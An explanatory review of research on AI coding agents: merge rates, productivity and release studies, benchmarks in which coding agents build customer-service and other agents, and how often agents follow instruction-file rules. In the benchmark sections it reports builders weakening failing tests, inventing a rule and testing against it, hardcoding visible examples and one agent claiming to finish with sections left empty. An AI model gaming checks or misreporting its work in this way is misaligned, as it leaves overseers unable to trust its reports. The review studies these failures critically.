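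About 6.5% of the comments did this. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many references, for instance when a reviewer describes a function without naming it. The odds rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, with most of the rise between small and medium-sized projects. Farrag found a similar pattern in human pull requests from the same repositories, and no solid evidence that larger codebases pose an extra problem for agents, even though an agent may see only part of the code.

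This suggests that people and agents both miss existing code as projects grow. It is weaker evidence of how often agents do so, because it includes only the cases that a reviewer noticed and commented on. Many of the agents' pull requests also came from developers who knew the project and could have told the agent where to look.

### Selected tasks and older models

People choose which tasks to give agents, so a merge rate of 84% for documentation doesn't mean that an agent can do 84% of a project's documentation work. Pinna and colleagues add that maintainers may review documentation less strictly than code. A misleading paragraph in a user guide doesn't fail any tests and may go unnoticed for months. The merge rate for performance work could be low partly because people give agents speculative ideas for speeding up code that was already fast enough.

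*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) also points out that a project enters AIDev because somebody used an agent there, so the dataset provides no evidence about projects where nobody tried one. It also excludes private companies, which may give agents different work and review it under different rules.

The records are also old for this field. The main subset ends in August 2025 and includes only 459 pull requests from Claude Code. More recent agents can handle much longer tasks, but their merge rates may not rise if people give them harder ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that use agents, the share of agents' pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for humans' pull requests. A pull request merged in 2026 is therefore more likely to have been reviewed first, by a person or at least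 by a tool.

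## From more code to shipped software

The bakery's customers don't benefit from a merged fix until somebody releases it, and a team that merges twice as many changes may not release twice as often. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code gets released. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot.

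The study covers autocomplete, which developers adopted in 2022, and two kinds of agent adopted in 2025, those that work beside a developer and those that work alone. It is a matched event study, which compares each developer's output before and after adopting a tool with that of a similar developer who never visibly adopted one. The matched developer had made about as many commits (saved sets of changes) in the preceding weeks and had opened a pull request at the same time of year, but one year earlier. Demirer and colleagues compared across years because developers who seem not to use AI today may use it privately, and those who really avoid it may be less active for other reasons.

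### Smaller gains at each stage

The table shows the average gain 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the separate estimates, because people who use agents generally keep using the older tools.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Agents working beside a developer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
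| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

The researchers put the cumulative gain in commits at about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with the first kind of agent added, and 180% with both kinds of agent. The total gain is about 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

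The 180% gain is an average of each developer's percentage change, so it doesn't mean that developers as a whole make nearly three times as many commits. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. With agents working beside them, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more.

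The release figure is also hard to interpret. For each week, the researchers took the projects a developer had worked on in the last twelve weeks and counted how many published a release, so developers who work on more projects will usually have more releases. Working alongside agents, developers worked on 26% more projects and had 20% more releases, so each project may have released no more often than before. The researchers also had to exclude developers whose projects had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, which left about 14,000 of roughly 121,000 adoptions of agents. If those were the busier developers, who tend to gain less at every stage, then the gain is smaller for releases than for commits partly because the two figures cover different people.

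### Checks for bias

Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy spell, in which case the tool gets credit for work they would have done anyway. Several checks suggest that this explains only part of the gain in commits. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and the gains lasted for at least 30 weeks. Early adopters of Claude Code also gained more after a stronger model came out in November 2025, which a busy spell at the time of adoption would not explain.

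The researchers repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear long-run effect on commits. Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was followed by 23% more commits. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper bound on the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% increase for agents working beside a developer still leaves an 86% increase.

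The same subtraction leaves a much smaller increase in releases. Docker adopters had 12% more releases, a larger increase than autocomplete adopters had. Subtracting those 12 points from the 20% increase among agent adopters leaves 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The study is therefore strong evidence that developers with agents produce more code, but much weaker evidence of how many more releases they ship.

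Demirer and colleagues also compare their autocomplete result with the 26% gain in pull requests from the early randomised trials of Copilot, which two of them helped write up. Their event study found 36% more commits but only 11% more pull requests, though the pull-request figure is within the trials' wide margin of error. Most use of agents is not publicly visible. Public traces identified only 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent in November 2025, although 73% of those people's use of it was in public projects.

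### New apps without more use

A release may still not reach any users, so the researchers also examined four marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026, though the increase began before agents were common. New apps on Google Play, after a long decline, reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then partly recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

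The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, for every marketplace except SourceForge. This total did not rise in any of these marketplaces. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18% to 31%.

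Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to discover and try apps than before. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They rule out a third, that the new apps serve people's individual tastes better, arguing that such apps would attract at least a modest audience. That argument seems too strong for iPhone apps, because most users never rate an app, and one with a few hundred satisfied users could easily have fewer than ten ratings. The researchers also had barely a year of app data from the period of coding agents.

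The researchers also acknowledge that they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and that the study largely misses software that companies write for their own use. The bakery's checkout, for example, would not appear in any of these stores.

### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work. Once code is written, somebody has to assemble it into a working change, review it and prepare a release. If AI speeds up only the writing, these later stages limit how much software ships.

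The limit's tightness depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that must follow it.

Take a single stage and, purely for illustration, give the two inputs equal weight. Output is then

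(0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI-assisted work and H is human work. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling A shrinks the first term from 0.5 to 0.0625, and output rises to 0.5625^(−1/3), or about 1.21. If A grows without limit, the first term disappears and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. So twice as much AI-assisted work raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

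The researchers' own version gives the earlier stage a weight of 0.75 and applies the formula five times, from lines of code to releases. They chose both values to fit the results for autocomplete, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. Starting from the 228% increase in lines, the model predicts gains of about 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. These predictions are fairly close to the measured gains.

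With the same values, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. The measured gain for agents working beside a developer is 20%, so if the model is right, those agents must also help with later stages.

The estimate of 0.25 is fragile. It comes from one tool in 2022, and the model assumes that the elasticity and the weight are the same at every stage. The estimate also depends heavily on the 228% increase in lines of code. Docker's adopters changed 183% more lines without AI, so autocomplete may have caused much less than the full increase. If so, the steep drop from lines to files, the main reason for the low elasticity, would be partly an artefact. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the estimate only suggestive.

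### What would loosen the limit

The 26% limit applies only while human work stays fixed. In the illustration, once A has doubled, doubling it again raises output only from 1.21 to 1.25, whereas increasing H by 50% would raise it to 1.68. Some of the extra H could come from developers using the time they save on coding to review code. The model omits this for simplicity, so it may understate the gain.

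Tools can also help at a later stage. Agents that work alone open pull requests themselves, which probably explains why they increased the number of pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. Somebody still has to review those pull requests, so the work may just wait for review instead. Agents that wrote code needing less review would help more, as would tools that made reviewers faster or could safely replace them.

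A team could also make the two inputs easier to substitute for each other, for example by relying on a good set of tests instead of having a person read every line, as happens now. The effect would be small at first but very large if AI-assisted work kept growing.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if AI-assisted work doubles | Gain if it is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
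| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |

(Both inputs have equal weight, and human work stays fixed.)

### Whole projects after they adopt agents

Agents' code may also add to the later work. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, with similar projects as controls. It separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor.

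| Average change after adoption | Agent was the first AI tool (401 projects) | Project already used an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% more | 3% more |
| Lines added | 77% more | 6% fewer |
| Warnings from SonarQube | 18% more | 19% more |
| Complexity | 35% more | 43% more |

(Complexity is SonarQube's score for how hard code is to follow.)

In the second group, only the rise in complexity is statistically distinguishable from zero. The interval for commits runs from about 14% fewer to 23% more, so a moderate gain is still possible. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these larger, more popular projects take more effort to coordinate, but they did not measure that effort. The gains are smaller than in the study of individual developers partly because many of a project's contributors may not use agents, and a developer can spread extra commits over several projects.

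The complexity figures are also less reliable than they look, because Agarwal and colleagues found some differences between adopters and controls before adoption, and complexity in the second group was already higher two months before. However, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found a similar pattern for Cursor. Projects worked significantly faster only in the first two months, while the decline in code quality persisted.

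In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the projects where an agent came first. Complexity rose by 27% in projects that kept an instruction file or other AI configuration with their code, and by 53% in those that didn't. They present the difference only as a hypothesis to test, because careful teams may be more likely both to write such files and to review code properly.

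Neither study of agents measured releases. They give some reason to expect more maintenance work, but do not show that it has delayed anything.

### Where the work waits

Demirer and colleagues show that the gains shrink before release, but they didn't record how long anyone spent on review, testing or debugging. Evidence about particular stages comes mostly from surveys and company data.

Code review is the most commonly suspected bottleneck. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), a talk on research by DORA, Google's software delivery research group, identifies it as one. The best recent data come from CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter, analyses more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Activity on unmerged branches of code had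 risen 40% since the start of the year, but most teams were not shipping any faster. The automated tests were passing more often and finishing sooner, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. This suggests that people have too little time to review and integrate changes, which fits the many unanswered pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues found. But the runs show only that unfinished work is accumulating, not what is delaying each change.

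The evidence that testing and release are weak points concerns reliability more than speed. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In DORA's 2024 survey, AI adoption was associated with lower throughput, the speed and efficiency with which teams deliver software. By 2025, it was associated with higher throughput, according to RedMonk (2025), but still with more instability, meaning less reliable releases. DORA concludes that teams have adapted for speed while their underlying systems can't yet handle the faster pace safely. DORA writes in its summary that AI "increases" instability, but a survey like this can show only a correlation. Teams under pressure to ship, for example, might both adopt AI and cut corners.

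Spotify's experience makes DORA's explanation more plausible. Its monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and it responded by changing its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its ability to roll back to an earlier version. This response shows where Spotify thought the extra code changes created risk, but it doesn't show that releases had slowed down.

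The main source on debugging is a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reported in October. The survey found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding code and maintenance. Undo paid for the survey, and it benefits if companies believe this because it sells AI tools for tracing the causes of software failures. The result agrees with the experiments in which people understood an agent's code less well, but it is weak evidence that debugging delays delivery more than review does.

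None of these sources measured how long teams take to settle requirements or architecture. The unused apps are the closest these sources come to evidence on this, since an agent can help someone publish an app that nobody needs. If that is common, deciding what to build may limit useful software more than review does, and faster review would only put more unneeded apps in the stores.

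## What happens when coding agents are asked to build agents

The trials with developers could not show whether agent systems are harder to build than other software, because no participant was asked to build one. Since June 2026, several research groups have given coding agents that task. In each of their benchmarks, a coding agent builds a finished agent, which the researchers run on held-out cases. The benchmarks differ most in how much the coding agent has to find out for itself.

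### A customer-service agent from a company's records

In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) from Princeton University and Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, tried to reproduce a real client project. In each of its 53 tasks, a coding agent must build a complete agent for an airline, a shop, a telecom company or a bank.

The researchers broke each company's written policy into single facts, such as the amount of a fee. They then used models to scatter those facts through typical business files, including handbooks, chat transcripts, spreadsheets, email threads, screenshots and recorded calls. The 2,868 files contain more than 5.5 million tokens of text, and the builder has to reconstruct the policy from them.

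In some tasks, the files leave out part of the policy. A language model plays the client and reveals the missing facts only if the builder asks. The finished agent has to use the client's own interface to its database, and in some tasks that interface has planted faults. For example, it may record a booking and then report a timeout, as if the booking had failed. Other tasks start from an existing agent with real defects, and the builder can repair that agent or replace it.

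The builder chooses from about twenty models to run inside its agent, and it has a budget for the average cost of a conversation. An easy budget is enough to use a leading model throughout, but a hard one covers only small models. The percentage by which the agent exceeds its budget is subtracted from its score, so an agent that handles 60% of conversations correctly but goes 10% over budget scores 50%. Shi and colleagues added the budget to make the task harder, because without one a builder could get a good agent by handing the policy and tools to a leading model.

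The builder can design the agent however it likes, but it has at most eight hours and no internet access. It can write its own simulated customers to test the agent, but it never sees the ones used for scoring. Each scoring customer has a goal, such as cancelling a flight, and a conversation passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer gets the right information.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was the best of six builders, passing 23.9%. The researchers compared it with reference agents that an expert built with a model's help.

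| Company | Tasks | Facts in the policy | Claude Opus 5 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Retail | 6 | 119 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| Telecom | 6 | 155 | 48.2% | about 94% |
| Banking | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% | 79.8% |
| All tasks | 53 | | 23.9% | 82.2% |

(The reference's telecom figure is calculated from its other scores.)

Banking accounts for most of the gap, because it has two-thirds of the tasks and by far the longest policy. If the four companies counted equally, Opus 5 would average about 46%. On retail, Opus 5 was only about 11 points behind the reference.

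The reference agents also had a large advantage. The expert helped write the benchmark and knew the facts that the builders had to recover, and the researchers counted only the best reference agent measured for each task. The gap between 23.9% and 82.2% therefore reflects the difficulty of both discovering the policy and building the agent. It doesn't measure how well a human team would do with the same records.

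### Unread records and unasked questions

The builders lost most marks on policy they had never read. In the tasks that included all the bank's records, each builder opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files. It ran 22 to 53 searches across the whole collection and built its agent from the results. Searching for a word works well in code, where a function has one name, but less well in phone transcripts, because people choose different words for the same thing, as Furnas and colleagues found. These agents passed about 1% of their conversations. One of them, asked to recommend a credit card, replied that it had no verified list of the bank's cards.

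The builders also rarely asked the client questions. In tasks with a client, 20 to 25 requirements could be learned only by asking, yet conversations with the client made up 0.3% of all the builders' actions. Builders asked only when two records conflicted or when one referred to a missing document, and sometimes not even then. One builder searched three times for a memo that set a minimum funding amount. The client would have given the figure, $2,500, in answer to a single question, but the builder called the gap "inherent to the task" and submitted its agent without asking.

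Builders that asked no questions scored an average of 0.16 on these tasks, and those that asked at least four scored 0.50. Asking may not account for the whole difference, because a more careful builder probably both asks more and builds better. But even a careful builder has to ask about requirements that only the client knows, so asking probably accounts for some of the difference.

The evidence on design is stronger because it includes an experiment. In 92% of cases, builders delivered a single model running in a loop with tools. For telecom, the researchers added one line to the builder's instructions, suggesting that the agent route requests by the customer's intent and review its tool calls, and the score rose from 31% to 67%. The builder could evidently write a better agent, but it hadn't looked for a better design once the first one worked. Some builders discarded such a design when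 they inherited one. None of the builders that inherited an agent ran it before rewriting it, so they couldn't tell which parts already worked.

Builders mismanaged the budget, more often by underspending than by overspending. Twenty-one builds overspent, and ten of those lost their whole score. In one case, the builder's own tests repeatedly showed the agent passing 49% of conversations at three times the permitted cost, but the builder submitted it anyway. Depending on the builder, agents used an average of 38% to 76% of the budget, compared with 96% for the reference agents, so most could have afforded a stronger model or longer instructions.

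All the builders noticed that the client's interface timed out after recording a booking. Some reported this to the client and learned the correct way to recover. One builder that didn't ask delivered an agent that told a customer a booking had failed when it had gone through. No builder noticed that search results continued on further pages, even when the marker for the next page appeared in a test.

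In six builds, all in the Kimi Code harness, the agent failed some of the builder's own tests, and the builder weakened the failing checks instead of fixing the agent. In one, the builder couldn't find a document that its records mentioned, so it made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed. Like the bakery's keyword test, this test could show only that the agent followed the builder's assumption.

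### A written requirement and two examples

Builders should do much better with a written requirement if their only problem is that they don't read records or ask questions. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave builders 25 tasks, each with a detailed written requirement. Ten ask for a new agent, ten ask for new capabilities in an existing one, and five ask the builder to raise a working agent's score on a benchmark. For the first twenty, the builder also gets two example cases and can submit its work to see how it does on them. The researchers then freeze the agent and run it on six held-out cases, which test only what the requirement states.

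In one task, a coding agent has to build an agent that translates scientific papers. The translation agent must keep the equations, figures and page order intact, and produce a viewer that links each paragraph to its translation. A grading model scores each result out of 100, including up to 35 points for a complete translation with the right terminology and up to 8 for the viewer. An agent scores zero on a case if it crashes, runs out of time or produces nothing readable. Within each group of tasks, all the agents built by the coding agents run on the same model, so differences between them come from how they were built.

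| Builder, in the Codex harness | New agents | Added capabilities | Remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

The last column covers the five benchmark tasks. A builder that raises an agent's score from 40 to 43 out of 100 has gained 3 of the remaining 60 points, or 5%. A negative figure means the agent got worse.

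These scores are low, considering that the builders didn't have to discover the requirements. Of the 50 new agents, 20 scored zero and only three scored above 50. However, the main comparison included no Claude model. A single build is also a poor measure of a builder's ability. When GPT-5.6 Sol built the same addition to a tutoring agent three times, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The harness also matters. On the translation task, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in Codex and 42.8 in OpenCode, with one build in each.

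### Good results on the visible cases

Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on the examples their builders could see but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One builder had written its two examples into the code.

This fall could mean that the builder left its agent unfinished, although it looks like extreme overfitting, in which the builder fits the agent to the visible cases at the expense of others. The two examples cover only a small part of the requirement, and Wang and colleagues designed the held-out cases to test the rest. An agent that handles only the part covered by the examples could therefore score 90 on them and 10 on the held-out cases.

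The five benchmark tasks allow a cleaner comparison because their visible and held-out cases come from the same pool. On these tasks, agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Some of that difference would arise even without overfitting, because the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases. This favours versions that scored well by chance, especially with only 10 to 50 visible cases per benchmark. Still, when the researchers reviewed the builders' work, they found agents fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

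The clearest examples come from PinchBench, a set of tasks for a personal assistant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote code that used keywords in a request to choose a prepared set of instructions for that type of task. The task types came from the visible cases.

| Builder | Change on 20 visible cases | Change on 40 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.1 points higher | 15.2 points lower |
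| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.4 points higher | 15.1 points lower |

This is the same problem as the bakery's keyword branch, on a larger scale. The builders started with a working agent, and their changes made it worse at handling requests they hadn't seen. The evidence is thin, however. It comes from two builds. Two others also scored lower on PinchBench's held-out cases, but only one of the four losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also didn't remove the keyword code and rerun the agents, so it is unclear how much of the loss that code caused.

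The result isn't evidence against routing in general, because the hint that doubled the telecom score also included an instruction to route requests, but by the customer's intent.

### Code that reads well and doesn't run

Some builders delivered code that looked complete but did little when it ran. Wang and colleagues had a model rate the code of every new agent without running it. Excluding Qwen3.6, which did badly on both measures, the average rating was 44.2 for agents that scored zero on the held-out cases and 45.8 for the others, so the ratings would have been almost useless to a reviewer trying to identify which agents worked.

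The new agent failed outright in 157 of 270 recorded runs on held-out cases. Only 15 runs reached the time limit, and nearly all the other failures were runs that stopped with an error. Ordinary programs can also stop with errors, and a builder can often find such faults by running its agent on more inputs. These failures are therefore weak evidence that agents need a different kind of engineering.

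Failures in the added capabilities were harder to notice. In 28 of the 33 cases where a builder delivered anything, some of the new capabilities were missing, unfinished or never used. One agent for writing documentation passed every automatic check but left four of the five required sections empty on every held-out case, then reported that it had finished.

Several changes to the builders' working conditions helped, though none solved the problem. One was giving them examples, although builders can overfit to these. Without any examples, a builder averaged 0 on the translation task and 4.2 on one that turns documents into slides. With two, it averaged about 34 on both. With four, it did no better on translation and fell to 15.2 on slides.

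The average translation score was 39.2 without instructions to write more test cases and run the whole agent, and 48.9 with them, a difference within the variation between builds. Prescribing a design made no real difference to translation and lowered the slides score from 29.6 to 7.4. The telecom hint therefore doesn't show that prescribing a design usually helps, since the design also has to suit the task.

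In another test, the researchers gave new agents 25 minutes per case instead of ten and required them to use a model and record its actions. No run reached the time limit, but the agents still averaged 31.5 on the held-out cases, compared with 70.3 on the visible ones.

### A score to aim for

Builders might do better with a simple goal and more feedback. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build agents that solve competition mathematics, answer science questions, write short programs, repair software projects or complete jobs at a command line. Each builder had up to 12 or 24 hours, during which it could score its agent on a development set and revise it. The final score came from different problems.

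Five of the 39 combinations of builder and task beat the human-built baseline on average. The clearest win was Claude Opus 4.7's on the command-line jobs, where its agents completed 39.3% and the baseline completed 32.6%. Two of the other wins were by about one percentage point or less. For mathematics, science and short programs, the baseline appears to have been only a minimal agent with a standard prompt, so most builders didn't improve on a very simple agent with up to 12 hours available.

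Results varied considerably between attempts. Three agents that Claude Opus 4.6 built to repair software solved 60%, 51% and 22% of their problems. Lu and colleagues contrast this with the steadier human baselines, but the comparison is uneven because they reran the same human-built agent three times, while the coding agents built a new one on each attempt. Three human teams starting from scratch would also have produced different agents.

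Weaker builders often stopped at a minimal design, or committed early to a poor one and spent their time on small errors in it. This resembles what happened in τ^τ-bench, but here the best agents for repairing software and for command-line jobs were also simple loops with a few tools, so a single loop isn't necessarily a bad design. The weaker builders' mistake was to settle on one without comparing it with alternatives.

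The code around the loop affected how well the agents did. One agent that Opus 4.7 built to repair software searched the project for names mentioned in the bug report before the model started work. Ordinary code stopped the agent from editing test files and checked each change for syntax errors. The agent solved 65.2% of its problems, slightly above the baseline's average of 63.7%. Some other agents scored zero because of a plain programming mistake. They didn't save answers as they went, so they lost everything when time ran out.

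Related benchmarks start with an agent that already works. In *AIE-Bench*, presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, an agent modifies itself or another agent to improve results on command-line and tool-calling tasks. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), models try to improve a single harness that has to work across several fields.

The builders did much better in the most recent study, *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026), which set six tasks in AI development and compared the results with established human-built systems. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human-built system on all six. For one task, the builder had six hours to write a harness for a coding agent from scratch, using only Python's standard library. The harness then had to fix bugs and write fast code for graphics processors, and its results were compared with those of Claude Code itself.

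Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index, while the other ten pairings of model and harness averaged 0.60, so its performance isn't yet typical of coding agents. The other five tasks involve training models or running them efficiently, and are weak evidence about building an agent that serves customers. But the harness task does involve building an agent, and it shows that a coding agent can do this well when it has a clear measure of success and nobody to consult.

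Zhou and colleagues tested a newer model than τ^τ-bench did, and on work where success is easier to measure. Their result therefore doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would read a bank's records more carefully than Opus 5 did, or whether agents are just easier to build when success is easy to measure.

### The same difficulty in ordinary software

Vague requirements also cause trouble in conventional software. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild 480 open-source projects, written in 12 programming languages, each from a short, deliberately incomplete request. The agent could ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user who knew the missing requirements. The researchers then ran each finished program on fixed inputs and compared its output with the original's.

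The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. No model built more than 13 programs, out of 480, that passed every case. Incomplete requirements can evidently cause a coding agent to fail even when the software it builds contains no model.

The agents in this benchmark did ask questions, using between 71% and 95% of their allowance on average, and the two best models recovered about 70% of the hidden requirements. Builders in τ^τ-bench may have asked less because they had thousands of files that seemed to contain the answers, whereas a request of a few hundred words has obvious gaps. A larger allowance didn't always help. When Peng and colleagues varied one model's allowance on 50 of the smaller projects, the model passed 22.9% of cases when allowed 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24.

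Agents also had trouble turning scattered information into a working program, even when they had all of it. On the same 50 projects, four of the six models did best with a complete specification and worse with the original request plus a list of answers to possible questions, though the list supplied everything the request left out. Builders in τ^τ-bench would have faced this problem even if they had read every file.

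Tests that the agent could run helped much more. In one experiment, researchers put example cases in the agent's workspace as files it could run, and the model's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though the agent could have obtained the same examples by asking. Two examples made a similar difference to the translation and slides agents in AgentSWE. In both kinds of software, builders did much better when they could check their work against a few correct cases.

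Agents also did better on example cases than on harder ones they couldn't see, though the difference was far smaller than in AgentSWE. Opus 4.8 passed 48.5% of the examples and 35.5% of the extra cases the researchers wrote to test difficult inputs. The examples in AgentSWE cover much less of the requirement, so its larger gap doesn't show that overfitting is worse when the product is an agent.

### How much of the difficulty belongs to agents

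The scores of 38.2% for ordinary software on ICAE-Bench and 23.9% for customer-service agents on τ^τ-bench don't establish that agents are harder to build. ICAE-Bench tested an older Claude model and had no serving budget, faulty interface or large collection of records. It also counts test cases, while τ^τ-bench counts conversations. Leaving out banking would reverse the order, since Opus 5 averaged 59% on the other three companies. Neither τ^τ-bench nor AgentSWE had the same builders write a conventional program with requirements of similar difficulty, so their low scores don't measure how much harder it is to build an agent.

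Many of the recorded failures would also ruin an ordinary software project. A coding agent building the bakery's checkout could just as easily miss a second page of search results, fail to ask when the bakers start work, or change a test to make it pass. These failures are a reason to supervise coding agents closely whatever they build.

The expert reference agents in τ^τ-bench are better evidence of a real difference. The expert who built them knew every rule, but the agents still failed about 18% of conversations. In ICAE-Bench, the original program passes every case because the researchers discarded any it failed. The comparison isn't exact, since a tight serving budget forced some reference agents to use weak models, and a simulated customer or a grading model can make mistakes. But it fits the view that a complete specification doesn't determine how an agent will behave.

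The choice of model and the cost of each conversation also have no close equivalent in the checkout. A builder has to run many conversations to find out whether a better model is worth its price. Judging by the agents that used half their budget, builders rarely seem to have done this properly. But ordinary software engineers also trade cost against performance, so this is a weaker argument for a separate discipline than the failures of the reference agents.

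Whether the builder had a good test explains some of these results. Opus 5.5 built an excellent harness when it had a clear measure, while builders without a reliable test of their customer-service agents often stopped at the first version that ran. But a measurable goal wasn't enough for most builders in the Meta-Agent Challenge, or for AgentSWE's builders, which had a score to raise but hardly improved it on held-out cases. A score on a few visible cases is useful only if the builder treats those cases as a sample of what customers will ask, and several builders treated them as the specification.

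## How far agents follow written rules

If a coding agent weakens its own tests or never asks the client a question, a team can add a line to its instructions. One line can make a large difference. In τ^τ-bench, a suggestion about design more than doubled the telecom score. But a model may not obey a rule that the team expects it to follow every time, such as "never change a test just to make it pass".

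### How an instruction file reaches the model

Suppose the bakery's project has a CLAUDE.md file with three rules. The agent should use the existing function for calculating baking days, run all the tests before it finishes, and never edit the price list, which another program generates. When a developer starts Claude Code, the harness finds this file, combines it with any others in the folders above, and adds the text to the model's input. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the text arrives as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the general instructions that open a session. If the harness condenses a long session, it rereads the project's main file from disk and adds it to the input again.

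From then on, the rule about the price list makes the model less likely to request an edit to that file. If the model requests one anyway, the rule doesn't stop it, because the harness checks requests against its permission settings, not against CLAUDE.md. If the team has blocked edits to the price list in those settings, the harness blocks the request. Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends settings for blocking actions and hooks for steps that must always happen. A hook is a command that the harness itself runs at a fixed point, such as after every edit or before every commit.

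Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) lists seven ways to instruct the agent. They differ in when an instruction loads, whether it persists through a long session and how much authority it has. Apart from hooks, they mostly supply text to the model at different times or places.

### Rules checked against real commits

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instruction files in 268 GitHub repositories with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while those files were in effect. They needed a separate script for each rule to check whether a commit complied.

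One language model extracted the rules. For each rule, another wrote ten candidate scripts and invented ten pairs of commits, one obeying the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script broadly agreed with it.

| Stage | Rules left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the instruction files | 14,902 | |
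| Explicit, concrete and visible in the finished files | 6,552 | Too vague, or compliance leaves no trace |
| Has an accepted script | 4,123 | No script passed enough tests, or no second script agreed |
| Applies to at least one commit | 2,053 | No commit touched the relevant type of file |

The bakery's rule about running the tests would drop out at the second stage, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran them. Rules about building and running a project fell from 767 to 189 at that stage. Security rules were hard to turn into scripts, and only 48 of 99 got one. The results therefore mainly describe rules about what the code should look like.

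A rule's compliance rate is the share of relevant commits that passed its script. The average was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. Small samples explain part of this split, since the median rule applied to three commits and a quarter of the rules applied to just one. But even among the 819 rules with at least five relevant commits, 86% had a compliance rate of either 0% or 100%.

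Faulty scripts may also explain some of the split. One of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that 27 didn't correctly implement their rule. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rule, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which could make a script fail almost every commit. Many other scripts passed a commit whenever they found no evidence either way. The first error lowers average compliance and the second raises it, but both can push the results for individual rules toward "always" or "never", so the true split is probably less sharp than the reported one.

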